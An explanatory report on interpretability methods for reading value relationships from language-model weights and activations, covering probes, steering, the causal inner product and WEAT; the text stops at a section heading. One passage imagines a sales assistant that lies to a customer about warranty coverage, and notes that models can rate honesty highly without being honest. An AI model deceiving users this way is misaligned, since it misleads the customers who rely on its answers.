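# Reading value relationships from a language model's weights and activations

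## How a language model stores and uses concepts

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. It computes a probability for every possible next word given the words so far, and a program that repeatedly picks words from those probabilities can hold a conversation, write code or give advice. Much of that advice involves values such as honesty, loyalty and the avoidance of harm. Researchers want to know how a given model relates these values to one another, for example whether loyalty to an employer counts for or against honesty with a customer. A behavioural measurement relies only on the model's outputs, using its ratings, its choices or people's judgements of its responses. A structural measurement uses the numbers inside the model: its weights, which stay fixed once training ends, and its activations, which are lists of numbers it computes for each text.

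The weights come from several rounds of training. *Speech and Language Processing*, a university textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), describes a first round in which the model learns to predict the next word across billions of words of text. This produces a base model, which can continue a text but has not been trained as an assistant. Developers then train it on instructions with suitable responses, and on pairs of responses in which a person or another model has chosen the better one. In this report, "instruction-tuned model" refers to the result.

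### From a prompt to the next word

Most current language models are transformers, a type of network. The software first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up each token's number in a fixed vocabulary. In an example from the same textbook's chapter *Transformers*, the prompt "Thanks for all the" becomes the numbers 5, 4000, 10532 and 2224. Each number identifies a row in a large table called the embedding matrix. That row is a list of numbers, or vector, that represents the token when it enters the network. The network also receives information about word order, which simple designs add to the first vector as a second one.

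The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part, which works on one token at a time. Each part computes an adjustment and adds it to the vector it receives. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream and describes it as the sum of the original embedding and the output of every earlier layer. In real models, each token's vector has hundreds to tens of thousands of entries. If it had only two, the vector for the last token of the prompt might start at (0.5, 0), and the first layer might add (1, 0.5) and the second (0.5, 0.5), giving (2, 1).

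The total mostly describes the current token in the early layers and the next token in the last layers. A researcher who reads an activation therefore has to specify which layer and token it came from.

The last step uses the unembedding matrix, a second table with one row for each token in the vocabulary. (Many models use a single table for both jobs.) The model takes the dot product of the final activation with every row: it multiplies matching entries and adds up the results. For the activation (2, 1) and a row (1, 1), the dot product is 2×1 + 1×1 = 3. This number is the token's score, or logit. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by raising the constant e, about 2.718, to the power of each score and dividing by the total:

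pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here zᵢ is the score of token i, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. With a vocabulary of three tokens, and leaving out a rescaling step that real models apply just before the unembedding, the arithmetic looks like this:

| Token | Unembedding vector | Score | exp(score) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fish | (1, 1) | 3 | 20.1 | 72% |
| help | (1, 0) | 2 | 7.4 | 27% |
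| of | (−1, 1) | −1 | 0.4 | 1% |

The program picks a token, usually at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the prompt and runs the whole computation again.

Two tokens with nearly the same row in the unembedding matrix get nearly the same score, whatever the activation is. This matters when reading meaning from the matrix, because closeness between rows primarily reflects which words are interchangeable as the next word.

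### Concepts as directions

A single entry of an activation rarely means anything by itself. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the residual stream, along with every matrix that reads from it or adds to it, would change every entry without changing the model's behaviour. So researchers look for directions, which are particular combinations of entries.

This work assumes the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a network stores a concept as a direction, and that the further an activation lies along that direction, the more of the concept is present in the text. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) gives a classic example from older word vectors. Subtracting the vector for "Spain" from the vector for "Madrid" and adding "France" gives a vector close to "Paris", as if the subtraction had isolated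 a direction for "capital of".

Researchers disagree about how much of the linear representation hypothesis to assume. The strong form, which covers every concept a network uses, is too broad, because some concepts, such as days of the week, can lie around a circle rather than along a single direction. The weak form covers only some concepts, so it is nearly impossible to refute, since anyone can dismiss a counterexample as a concept it doesn't cover. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) argues that a testable claim has to name one model, one location inside it, one concept and one set of texts. That seems right, and it is useful to look for these details when reading this literature, because a direction for honesty found in the middle layers of one model using short stories tells you little about the top layer or about chat transcripts.

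Researchers mostly compare two directions using the cosine, which is the dot product divided by the product of the vectors' lengths. A vector's length is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) both have length 5 and their dot product is 24, so their cosine is 24/25, or 0.96. The cosine is 1 for (3, 4) and (6, 8), because they point the same way and the cosine ignores length. It is 0 for (3, 4) and (−4, 3), which are at right angles, and −1 for (3, 4) and (−3, −4), which point in opposite directions. Some researchers instead measure angles with a causal inner product, which accounts for how the unembedding vectors vary together.

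The simplest way to find a direction is to take a difference of means. Suppose two honest texts produce the activations (3, 5) and (5, 5), and two dishonest ones produce (0, 2) and (2, 0). The averages are (4, 5) and (1, 1), and subtracting the second from the first gives (3, 4) as the honesty direction. To read a new text, one scales the direction to length 1, giving (0.6, 0.8), and takes its dot product with the text's activation. An activation of (2, 1) gives 1.2 + 0.8 = 2.

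A linear probe starts from the same labelled activations but fits the weights to predict the label. In this example, the weights (1, 1) give the honest texts scores of 8 and 10 and the dishonest texts scores of 2 and 2, so a cut-off at 5 separates them. In real data, the fitted weights and the difference of means can point in noticeably different directions, because the probe can use any entry that helps predict the label.

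Both methods depend heavily on the example texts. If the honest examples are also more formal, the direction will be partly a direction for formality, and the calculation won't reveal this. In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) try to control for this through the prompt. For a concept, they ask the model how much of it a passage contains and record the activation at the last token before the answer. For something the model does, such as lying, they run the same material under two instructions, one that calls for lying and one that doesn't, and compare the activations token by token. They then mostly use a third method to get a direction, taking the main axis along which the paired differences vary.

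Researchers often grade a probe by its AUROC, the chance that it scores a random positive case above a random negative one. If an honesty probe gives two new honest texts scores of 9 and 4 and two dishonest ones 6 and 1, the honest text scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

### Steering and ablation

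Even a perfect AUROC shows only that the activation contains information about honesty, which the later layers may not use. Lee and colleagues distinguish these two claims as formation and use, and a probe gives evidence only about formation. To test use, researchers change the activation and observe the effect on the output.

In steering, researchers add the honesty direction to the activation. Adding (3, 4) to the activation (2, 1) gives (5, 5), which raises the reading along the honesty direction from 2 to 7. The model continues from the altered activation, and the researchers compare the resulting text with what the model writes without the change.

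Ablation removes the part of the activation that lies along the direction. For an activation a and a direction v, the new activation is a − (a·v / |v|²)v, where |v| is the length of v. In the example, the reading is 2 and the direction is (0.6, 0.8), so ablation subtracts (1.2, 1.6) from (2, 1). This leaves (0.8, −0.6), whose dot product with the direction is 0. If the model's answers about honesty get worse after ablation, it was probably relying on the direction.

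Steering shows that a direction can change the output, but not that it normally does. A strong enough push can take the activation far outside the range the model normally produces, and the text may then change or become incoherent for reasons unrelated to the concept. Pushing equally hard in a random direction helps check for this. Ablation gives evidence about whether the model needs the direction. Zou and colleagues also describe a recovery experiment, which removes a concept entirely, restores only the identified activity, and measures how much of the performance returns.

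### Measuring values from outputs

Behavioural methods need no access to the model's weights or activations. The most direct is a rating prompt, such as "How wrong is it to lie to a friend, on a scale from 1 to 7?" A finer version uses the probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers. Zou and colleagues, for example, gave their models seven phrases for how true a statement is, assigned the phrases evenly spaced values from −1 to 1, and averaged the values, weighted by each phrase's probability. A model that puts 60% on the top phrase and 40% on the next scores 0.6×1 + 0.4×0.67, or about 0.87.

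Ratings are easy to collect, but if a model rates honesty and loyalty both at 7, we can't tell from the ratings how it trades them off. In a forced choice, the model has to name one of two options. The choice is repeated many times in both orders, because the model may simply favour whichever option comes first. If it picks option A in 80 of 100 trials when A comes first and in 60 of 100 when A comes second, the fair estimate is the average, 70%.

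Judged responses are closer to ordinary use. The model writes an open-ended answer to a realistic request, and a person or a second model scores the answer against written criteria, such as whether it put the customer's interest ahead of the seller's. The drawback is that the result also depends on the judge.

With many options, forced choices pile up into a large table of percentages, and researchers often summarise it with fitted utilities. Each option gets one score, and a computer adjusts the scores until the differences between them predict the observed choices as well as possible. Under the usual logistic model,

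P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d)),

where d is A's score minus B's. With d = 0 this is 50%. With d = 1, exp(−1) is about 0.37, and 1/1.37 is 0.73, so a gap of 1 means that the model picks A 73% of the time. It is softmax again with only two candidates: "fish" led "help" by 1 in the table above, and between those two alone it would win 73% of the time.

The scores have no natural zero, since adding 10 to all of them changes no prediction. They also assume that all the preferences fit on a single scale, which may be false. If the model picks A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time, each gap is 1, so A should score 2 above C and be picked over it about 88% of the time. If the model usually picks C over A instead, its preferences are circular and no set of scores can describe them. Checking how well the scores fit is therefore as important as the scores themselves.

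### Association, representation and disposition

The word "value" can hide three different findings, and it is easy to take evidence for one of them as evidence for another.

Associations between words come from how people use language. An earlier draft of *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) gives the example of coffee and cup, which share almost no features but appear together because people drink coffee out of cups. "Honesty" and "trust" are associated in much the same way. Opposites can also be associated, because they can fill many of the same places in a sentence, as in "she gave an honest answer" and "she gave a dishonest answer."

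A model has a representation of a value if something in its activations tracks whether a text upholds or violates that value, regardless of the words the text uses. A story about a man who finds a wallet and returns it to its owner should register as honest even if it never uses the word "honest".

A model has a disposition to act on a value if it tends to act on that value, including when something in the situation favors acting against it.

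A language model can associate "honest" with "truthful" and represent honesty in its activations without being disposed to tell the truth. Suppose a retailer trains a sales assistant on transcripts in which the sellers who closed the deal had often lied about the warranty. In the assistant's unembedding matrix, "honest" still lies close to "truthful", and a probe on its activations still separates honest from deceptive sales talk, including in the assistant's own messages. But when a customer asks if the warranty covers a cracked screen, the assistant says it does, even though the contract in its prompt excludes screens. The assistant can have a representation of honesty and still lie, just as a model needs some representation of honesty to write a convincing swindler in a novel. If adding the honesty direction to its activations made the assistant tell the truth, the direction would have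 a causal effect on its answers, but the assistant would still lie to customers when used without steering.

One reason to examine a model's weights and activations is that its answers about its values can be misleading. Preference training rewards approved responses, so a model can learn to rate honesty highly without learning to be honest when, for example, it describes a product's warranty. Telling the model to answer as a ruthless trader may also change its ratings within a single conversation, without changing its weights. Other questions are about the model's internal state by definition. Zou and colleagues call a model truthful if it avoids asserting falsehoods and honest if it asserts what it believes. An honest model can therefore be wrong, and checking its statements against the facts doesn't establish whether it was lying. Measuring weights and activations only partly avoids the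 problems with training and role-play, because the training that changes the answers also changes the weights, and a role-play prompt changes the activations.

The case for watching behaviour is simpler. The customer with the cracked screen sees the assistant's reply, not its activations, so the harm comes from the reply. And when a developer keeps the weights private, outsiders can measure only behaviour.

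## Measuring angles between concepts with the unembedding matrix

The unembedding matrix is a convenient place to compute how two concepts relate, because anyone who has a model's weights can read it without running the model. But the cosine between two directions depends on the choice of inner product, which training doesn't determine. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) proposed the causal inner product, which other researchers have since applied to languages, grammar and the vectors of value words.

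### Concept directions from word pairs

Park and colleagues define a concept as a feature of a text that one can change while leaving the rest alone, such as its language or the sex of the person it describes. They consider only concepts with two values and order the two values, so that male→female and female→male are opposite directions. A counterfactual pair is two words that differ only in the concept, such as "king" and "queen" or "actor" and "actress".

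If the model stores male→female as a direction, subtracting the vector for "king" from the vector for "queen" should give nearly the same direction as subtracting "man" from "woman". In practice the differences vary, so Park and colleagues average the differences over all their pairs.

A word's score is the dot product of its row with the final activation, so the gap between the scores of "queen" and "king" is the dot product of the activation with the difference between their rows. If the differences for all the pairs lie along one direction u, the activation's dot product with u gives the log-odds of the female word over the male one, up to a positive factor for each pair. The direction therefore works as a linear probe on the final activation, without being fitted to labelled texts. A fitted probe for sex could pick up on French if the French texts used to fit it were disproportionately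 about men, but the word pairs wouldn't introduce that correlation.

Two concepts are causally separable if every combination of their values makes sense. Male→female and English→French are separable, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" fill all four combinations. English→French and English→Russian are not, because a word can't be French and Russian at once. The researcher judges separability from the concepts' meanings before looking at the model.

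### From separability to a formula

An inner product generalises the dot product. It combines two vectors u and v as uᵀMv, where M is a symmetric matrix that gives every nonzero vector a positive length. When M is the identity matrix, this is the ordinary dot product. Park and colleagues call an inner product causal if it is 0 for every pair of causally separable concepts, which puts them at right angles.

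Solving for M directly would require directions for thousands of separable concepts, and nobody has that many good word lists. Park and colleagues instead assume that if a token is drawn at random from the vocabulary, with every token equally likely, its reading on one concept is uncorrelated with its reading on any separable concept. For example, learning that a word is French tells you next to nothing about whether it refers to a man or a woman. The assumption applies only to the list of tokens, so the two readings could still be correlated in ordinary text.

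This connects M to the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors, C, which records how much each entry varies across the vocabulary and how each two entries vary together. It doesn't yet select a formula. In a space of d dimensions, d positive numbers remain free, one for each concept in a complete set of separable ones. Park and colleagues set them all to 1, which gives M = C⁻¹, and they acknowledge that no principle singles out this choice. The formula for the cosine is then

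cos(u, v) = uᵀC⁻¹v / √(uᵀC⁻¹u · vᵀC⁻¹v).

The choice of free numbers affects the measured angles. Each free number sets the unit of length for one concept, and setting them all to 1 treats every concept as varying equally across the vocabulary. Suppose C is the identity matrix, two separable concepts lie along (1, 0) and (0, 1), and a mixture of the two lies along (1, 1). With both free numbers at 1, the cosine between the first concept and the mixture is 0.71. If they are 4 and 1 instead, M has 1/4 and 1 on its diagonal and the cosine drops to 0.45. Both versions satisfy the assumption and put the separable concepts at right angles. The theory therefore supports the formula's zero cosines but gives much less support to any particular intermediate value, and most of the interesting claims about related concepts are about intermediate values.

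### Directions in activation space

The same theory gives a way to build a steering vector from word pairs. Adding a male→female vector to the final activation should raise the odds of "queen" over "king" without changing the odds of "King" over "king". Its dot product must therefore be positive with u, the unembedding direction for male→female, and zero with the unembedding direction for every concept separable from male→female. The vector a = C⁻¹u meets both conditions. Its dot product with another unembedding direction v is vᵀC⁻¹u, which is zero whenever the two concepts are separable.

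To compare two such vectors, a = C⁻¹u and b = C⁻¹v, one needs a measure that returns the same answer as before. The covariance itself does this:

aᵀCb = uᵀC⁻¹CC⁻¹v = uᵀC⁻¹v.

The inner product for unembedding directions therefore uses the inverse covariance matrix, and the one for activation directions uses the covariance matrix C. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (Nguyen and Leng, 2025) follows this rule in one version of its method, which multiplies differences between activations by the square root of C before measuring their length.

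It is easy to use the wrong matrix, since both kinds of direction are lists with the same number of entries. Take a covariance of [[2, 1], [1, 2]], whose inverse is [[2/3, −1/3], [−1/3, 2/3]], and compare the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1):

| Measure | Suitable for | Inner product | Squared length of each | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary dot product | neither, in this theory | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Inverse covariance | unembedding directions | −1/3 | 2/3 | −0.5 |
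| Covariance | activation directions | 1 | 2 | +0.5 |

The same two lists of numbers can be unrelated, opposed or aligned, depending on the measure. If they are unembedding directions, the correct cosine is −0.5. Their partners in activation space are (2/3, −1/3) and (−1/3, 2/3), and the covariance also gives these a cosine of −0.5. Applying the inverse covariance to the partners by mistake would give −0.93.

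### The experiments on LLaMA-2 and Gemma

Park and colleagues tested the method on LLaMA-2-7B, a base model with 32,000 tokens and 4,096 entries in each vector. They gathered word pairs for 27 concepts, many of them from an existing collection of word analogies. The concepts included verb forms (accept→accepts), plurals, capital cities, male→female, four language contrasts, and common words with rarer synonyms (bad→terrible). Both words in a pair had to be single tokens, which ruled out "princess" because LLaMA-2 splits it into "prin" and "cess". This requirement left some concepts with very few examples. Noun→plural had 63 pairs, male→female had 11, and pronoun→possessive (he→his) had 4.

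They first checked whether the differences between the words in each pair point in the same direction for a given concept. For each pair, they computed the concept direction from the remaining pairs and projected the held-out difference onto it. They did the same with the differences between 100,000 random pairs of words. The real pairs aligned with the concept direction much better than the random ones for every concept except thing→part (bus→seats). This is the most convincing result in the paper because it has both a held-out test and a random baseline.

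Park and colleagues then computed the inverse-covariance cosine between every pair of concepts and plotted the absolute values as a heatmap. Most were near zero. The larger values fell in blocks of related concepts, such as verb forms or language contrasts. Capitalisation also had larger values with every language contrast except French→Spanish, and they attributed the exception to French and Spanish having similar capitalisation rules.

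Park and colleagues were surprised that ordinary cosines gave a heatmap fairly similar to the inverse covariance's in LLaMA-2, though the two measures differed on particular concepts. Common→rare had a high ordinary cosine with many concepts it should be separable from, and the inverse covariance mostly removed this. English→French had low ordinary cosines with the other language contrasts, but under the inverse covariance it overlapped with French→German and French→Spanish and stayed near zero with German→Spanish, which doesn't involve French. In Gemma-2B, a small Google model, ordinary cosines showed no sensible pattern, while the inverse covariance still did. Gemma uses the same table to read tokens in and to score them, which Park and colleagues suspect is why ordinary cosines failed there.

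The behavioural checks were narrow but went well. Taking the dot product of the final activations with the French→Spanish direction, which was built only from word pairs, separated French from Spanish Wikipedia passages. Using the male→female direction instead did not. The steering test used 15 prompts that lead to "king", such as "Long live the". Adding the male→female vector C⁻¹u raised the odds of "queen" over "king" without changing the odds of "King" over "king". At the highest strength, "queen" was the most likely next word after "Long live the", and "king" was no longer in the top five. After "In a monarchy, the ruler is usually a", the top word became "woman".

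So for grammar, language and sex, the directions predict and control which word comes next. Extending this to values would be much harder. Nguyen and Leng point out that even "king" and "queen" are an ambiguous pair, which could also represent words in k→words in q, or one card in a deck→the card below it. Some concepts also have no pair of words to represent them. For example, "The earth is flat" is untrue, but no single token in it expresses that.

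### Random directions are nearly orthogonal too

A serious problem with the heatmaps is that most directions in a space this large are nearly at right angles anyway. *Epistemology of Generative AI* (2026) explains that the dot product of two random vectors of length 1 has a mean of zero and a variance of 1/n in n dimensions. In 4,096 dimensions the standard deviation is 1/64, so a typical cosine is about 0.016. A cosine of 0.01 could therefore come from two causally separable concepts or from two arbitrary lists of words.

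Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2024) raised this point against Park and colleagues in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*. They whitened the vectors by multiplying them by C^(−1/2), so that the ordinary cosine between the whitened vectors equals the inverse-covariance cosine between the originals. After whitening, even randomly generated unembedding vectors showed the same geometry as the trained ones. They concluded that the orthogonality results are "trivially true in high-dimensional spaces".

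Whitening makes the problem worse because it shrinks the cosines between random vectors. If the vectors vary equally in k dimensions and hardly at all in the others, a typical cosine between two random ones is about 1/√k, or 0.1 for k = 100. Whitening stretches the other dimensions until all 4,096 vary equally, which lowers the typical cosine to 0.016 but adds no information about meaning. This effect could explain much of why the heatmap for Gemma is tidier.

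Still, the objection applies only to the zeros in the heatmap. Separable concepts may really be orthogonal in the model, but the zeros are poor evidence for it. The 27 concepts form 351 pairs, and if their directions were random, only about one pair would have a cosine larger than 0.047 in absolute value. Chance therefore can't explain whole blocks of related concepts with substantial overlaps.

Contrasts can overlap because they share words. For example, accept→accepts and accept→accepting both subtract the vector for "accept". If x, y and z are three unrelated vectors of equal length, then y − x and z − x have a cosine of 0.5 because both contain −x. Averaging over many word pairs doesn't remove this effect. Some of the overlap among verb forms would therefore appear even if the word lists were nonsense, as long as they shared entries in the same way.

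As a control, researchers could build fake concepts from random tokens, with the same number of pairs, similar word frequencies and the same pattern of shared words, and measure their overlap using the same covariance. They should record which real concepts they consider related before looking at the results, and those concepts should overlap more than their fake counterparts. A second control would test whether the particular axes of the covariance matter by keeping the variances along the main axes but replacing the axes with random ones. If the results stay the same, the meaning of the original axes contributed nothing to them.

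### Tests and uses in 2026

Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026) ran this second control in *Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts*. To use a concept direction from one language in another, they aligned the two sets of vectors with a rotation, and they tested whether whitening the vectors first improved the match. Across 17 models and four language pairs, whitening beat the plain rotation 50.3% of the time. Whitening with random axes and the same variances beat it 51.0% of the time, and the difference was not significant (p = 0.95).

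This is a clear negative result for their transfer method, but it is weaker evidence about the causal inner product. Whitening did no better than chance, so there was no benefit for the random axes to account for. Their concept directions also came from activations, which by the derivation above call for the covariance matrix, but they whitened them with its inverse. The result therefore doesn't show how the correct matrix would have performed.

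Acharya and colleagues' other finding fits the theory better. They sorted the axes of the unembedding matrix from high variance to low and asked where concept directions lie. Directions taken from activations tended towards the low-variance end. Counting from the high-variance end, they had to include axes covering 93% of the total variance, on average, to account for half of such a direction's squared length, compared with 76% for random directions. This gap was almost absent in two Llama models and reversed in one other model. Directions built from unembedding rows tended towards high variance. They suggest that transformers move concepts into low-variance regions, where the concepts interfere less with grammar.

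The relation a = C⁻¹u alone predicts such a shift, because it divides each component of an unembedding direction by the variance along that axis. In the worked example, the variance is 3 along (1, 1) and 1 along (1, −1). The unembedding direction (1, 0) has half its squared length on each axis, while its activation partner, (2/3, −1/3), has only 10% of its squared length on the high-variance axis. The opposite leanings are therefore mild evidence that Park and colleagues relate the two sides correctly.

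In *When Language Representations Interact*, Marinov, Sharma and colleagues (2026) applied the method to all 28 contrasts between eight Germanic and Romance languages, in Qwen3-4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. Most pairs of contrasts with no language in common were nearly orthogonal. They concede that whitening can produce this result, so they examine the exceptions, which correspond to how closely the languages are related. For instance, the direction for Italian→Portuguese partly separates French texts from Spanish ones.

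Examining the exceptions is the right response to the objection, but related languages also share spellings, which can mean they share tokens. Marinov and colleagues think the pattern is too consistent across contrasts and models to come from vocabulary alone. A control matched for shared tokens would show how much of the pattern comes from vocabulary. Marinov and colleagues also find that languages of one family form the corners of a simplex, the many-dimensional version of a triangle. This finding deserves little weight because Golechha and colleagues got simplices from random concepts.

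Marinov and colleagues added language directions to the activations, which systematically shifted the odds of individual words but gave only limited control over the text the models then generated.

Lee and colleagues note that the theory covers only the last layer, because it starts from the step that turns the final activation into scores. Haim and McNamee (2026), in *Depth-Wise Emergence of Prediction-Centric Geometry in Large Language Models*, give an experimental reason to take this limit seriously. They gave three models calendar problems, such as which month comes four months after May, and steered the activations layer by layer. Changing the activation of a month in the question had the larger effect on the answer in roughly the first two thirds of the layers, while changing the activation of the final token had the larger effect in the last third. They suggest that different inner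 products may suit different depths. A researcher who uses the unembedding covariance on a middle layer is therefore also assuming that it suits that layer, and needs to test this.

### Changes that leave the outputs identical

Some angles can change without changing the model's output, because the softmax takes only scores as input and many different sets of vectors produce the same probabilities.

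The simplest change adds the same vector β to every row of the unembedding matrix. This adds the same amount, the dot product of the activation with β, to every token's score, so the softmax gives the same probabilities as before. But the cosine between two rows can change. For example, the rows (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a cosine of 0, but adding (1, 1) to both gives (2, 1) and (1, 2), which have a cosine of 0.8. Differences between rows, such as "queen" minus "king", stay the same because β cancels. The covariance of the rows also stays the same, because it measures deviations from the average row, which shifts by β too.

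The other change transforms the two sides in opposite ways. Multiply every unembedding row γ by an invertible matrix A, and every final activation λ by A⁻ᵀ, the transpose of its inverse. The scores are the same as before:

(A⁻ᵀλ)ᵀ(Aγ) = λᵀA⁻¹Aγ = λᵀγ.

In the small vocabulary used earlier to illustrate the softmax, "fish" had the row (1, 1), "help" had the row (1, 0), and the activation was (2, 1), which gave scores of 3 and 2. If we double the first entry of each row and halve the first entry of the activation, the rows become (2, 1) and (2, 0) and the activation becomes (1, 1). The scores are still 3 and 2, but the ordinary cosine between "fish" and "help" rises from 0.71 to 0.89.

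The inverse-covariance cosine passes this test. When the rows change to Aγ, their covariance changes to ACAᵀ, and for two directions u and v

(Au)ᵀ(ACAᵀ)⁻¹(Av) = uᵀAᵀA⁻ᵀC⁻¹A⁻¹Av = uᵀC⁻¹v.

The same algebra works for activation directions with the covariance. The results for the common quantities are:

| Quantity | Same vector added to every row | Opposite transformations of rows and activations |
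|---|---|---|
| Probability of each token | unchanged | unchanged |
| Ordinary cosine between two rows | changes | changes |
| Ordinary cosine between two word differences | unchanged | changes |
| Dot product of an activation with a word difference | unchanged | unchanged |
| Inverse-covariance cosine between two word differences | unchanged | unchanged |
| Covariance cosine between two activation differences | unchanged | unchanged |

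This is arguably a better reason than causal separability to use the inverse covariance, since it requires no assumption about how concepts spread over the vocabulary. It also shows why centring matters. Acharya and colleagues averaged the products of the raw rows without subtracting the mean, so adding a constant to every row changes their matrix.

Other formulas also pass both tests. For example, a covariance that weights each token by its frequency in ordinary text would pass, but would generally give different angles.

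### When an angle belongs to the model

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) offers a test for when these transformations matter. If changing a model's parameters can change a measured quantity while the model still computes exactly the same function, then the quantity is a property of that particular set of parameters, and a claim about the model can't rest on it. This test addresses the objection that the transformations are only algebra because a trained model's vectors are fixed.

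Ordinary cosines in the unembedding matrix often fail this test. Many models multiply each entry of the final activation by a learned weight just before the unembedding. In a model with a separate unembedding matrix, such as LLaMA-2, halving the first of these weights and doubling the first column of the matrix changes the cosines between rows but leaves every output the same. This doesn't work in the same form in Gemma, because changing the table it shares between input embedding and unembedding would also change how the model processes its input.

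Measuring angles is better justified in the residual stream. Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues (2026), in *How to Track Your Tangent Space*, argue that the zero point and the ordinary measure of length are not arbitrary there. Layers add their results to the stream, which gives zero a special role, and a common normalisation step divides each activation by its ordinary length. The rotation that Elhage and colleagues describe preserves the zero point and lengths, and leaves every cosine unchanged. Stretching one axis would change the lengths that the normalisation step divides by, so it would generally change the function the model computes.

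Inside an attention head, by contrast, the cosines between vectors can change without changing the model's behavior. The head compares tokens through the dot product of one vector, the query, with another, the key. Transforming all the queries by an invertible matrix and all the keys by its inverse transpose preserves these dot products but can change the cosines between keys. This is true even in models whose method for encoding word order restricts the allowed transformations. Yao and colleagues give the example of KeyDiff, which saves memory by discarding keys according to their cosines with one another. KeyDiff could discard different tokens for two sets of parameters that compute the same function.

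Yao and colleagues accept that the geometry of one trained set of parameters is a fact about that set, but they ask anyone who claims more to show that the geometry recurs across training runs. That seems fair, and useful for angles between values, where the claim is usually about how "the model" relates two concepts.

### Why a probe is not a steering vector

The same reasoning shows that steering vectors and probes, which researchers often treat as interchangeable, transform differently. If we multiply the activations by a matrix B, we also have to multiply a steering vector by B, because steering adds it to the activations. We have to multiply a probe by B⁻ᵀ to keep its scores the same.

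In the honesty example, the difference of means was (3, 4) and the probe was (1, 1), which gave the two honest texts scores of 8 and 10. If we double the first entry of every activation and adjust the next matrix to compensate, the honest texts move from (3, 5) and (5, 5) to (6, 5) and (10, 5), and the difference of means becomes (6, 4). The probe has to become (0.5, 1) to keep the scores at 8 and 10. The dot product between the probe and the steering vector, which measures how much steering raises the probe's score, is 7 both times, but their cosine falls from 0.99 to 0.87.

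Yao and colleagues prove that, in two or more dimensions, the only rule for converting probes into steering vectors that respects every invertible change of this kind is the one that sends everything to zero, so a researcher has to supply an inner product. In the causal inner product, unembedding directions serve as probes, activation directions serve as steering vectors, and C⁻¹ converts one into the other. A researcher who adds raw probe weights to an activation is using the ordinary dot product for the conversion, usually without saying so.

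In *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (2026), a later paper from the same group, Park, Nief and colleagues call adding a probe to an activation a "type mismatch" and propose an alternative. For each activation, they compute the average unembedding vector, weighting each token by the probability the model gives it. They add the probe to this average, then find the activation that would produce the new average. They prove that, of all the activations that reach a given probe score, this one changes the predicted probabilities least in Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The proof takes the probe as given, so a probe that captures the wrong concept will still steer the model towards that concept.

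They tried their method on Gemma-3-4B with a prompt ending "what it costs US taxpayers to build and", using a probe for third-person verb forms. The method moved probability from "maintain" and "operate" to "maintains" and "operates". Adding the probe directly also moved a good deal of probability onto the unrelated word "to".

The new method also accounts for the model's current probabilities, which the older formula leaves out. For a small step, adding a probe w to the average is the same as adding C_λ⁻¹w to the activation, where C_λ is the covariance of the unembedding vectors weighted by those probabilities. If every token is equally likely, C_λ is just C, and this is the step that Park, Choe and Veitch used in 2023. In real text, the probabilities are far from equal. After "Long live the", a few words such as "king" and "queen" have most of the probability, and the likely words are different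 in another sentence. The angle between two concepts under this geometry therefore depends on the input text as well as on the model's weights.

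## Comparing value words in a model's vocabulary vectors

Researchers compared words by the angles between their vectors before transformers existed. Systems such as word2vec and GloVe gave every word one fixed vector, called a word embedding, learned from the words that tend to appear near it. In 2017 Aylin Caliskan, Joanna Bryson and Arvind Narayanan used these vectors to look for human prejudices in text. Later attempts to compare value words use much the same calculation as their method, the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT).

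### The Word Embedding Association Test

WEAT is modeled on the Implicit Association Test from psychology, in which people sort words into categories. Psychologists take faster sorting as a sign that a person associates two categories. Caliskan and colleagues replaced reaction times with cosines between word vectors. *Effect of dimensionality change on the bias of word embeddings* (2023) illustrates this with flowers and insects as the target words, comparing how close each set lies to pleasant words.

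For a target word t and two lists of attribute words, A and B, the association is

s(t) = (average cosine of t with the words in A) − (average cosine of t with the words in B).

The effect size compares two lists of target words, X and Y:

d = (average of s over X − average of s over Y) / (standard deviation of s over all the target words).

Here is an example with invented cosines and one attribute word on each side:

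| Target word | Cosine with "lovely" | Cosine with "awful" | Association |
|---|---|---|---|
| rose | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| tulip | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| wasp | 0.2 | 0.5 | −0.3 |
| moth | 0.3 | 0.4 | −0.1 |

The average association is 0.4 for the flowers and −0.2 for the insects, a difference of 0.6. The standard deviation of the four values is 0.32, so the effect size is 0.6/0.32, or 1.9.

An effect size of 1.9, close to the maximum of 2, means that the association separates the two lists cleanly, but the association itself may be tiny. If every number in the last column were a tenth as large, the effect size would still be 1.9, because the standard deviation would shrink in proportion.

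Researchers check whether the gap could be due to chance by reshuffling the target words between the two lists and counting how often a random split gives a gap at least as large as the real one. Four words can be split into two pairs in six ways, and only the real split gives a gap of 0.6, so the probability of getting a gap this large by chance is one in six. The lists therefore need to be much longer than these. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) cites a 2019 proof by Ethayarajh and colleagues that WEAT systematically overestimates bias.

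Caliskan and colleagues found many human prejudices in the vectors. For example, words such as "brother" and "grandfather" were more closely associated with science than the corresponding female words were, according to *A Survey on Bias and Fairness in Natural Language Processing* (2022).

### Whether association scores predict behaviour

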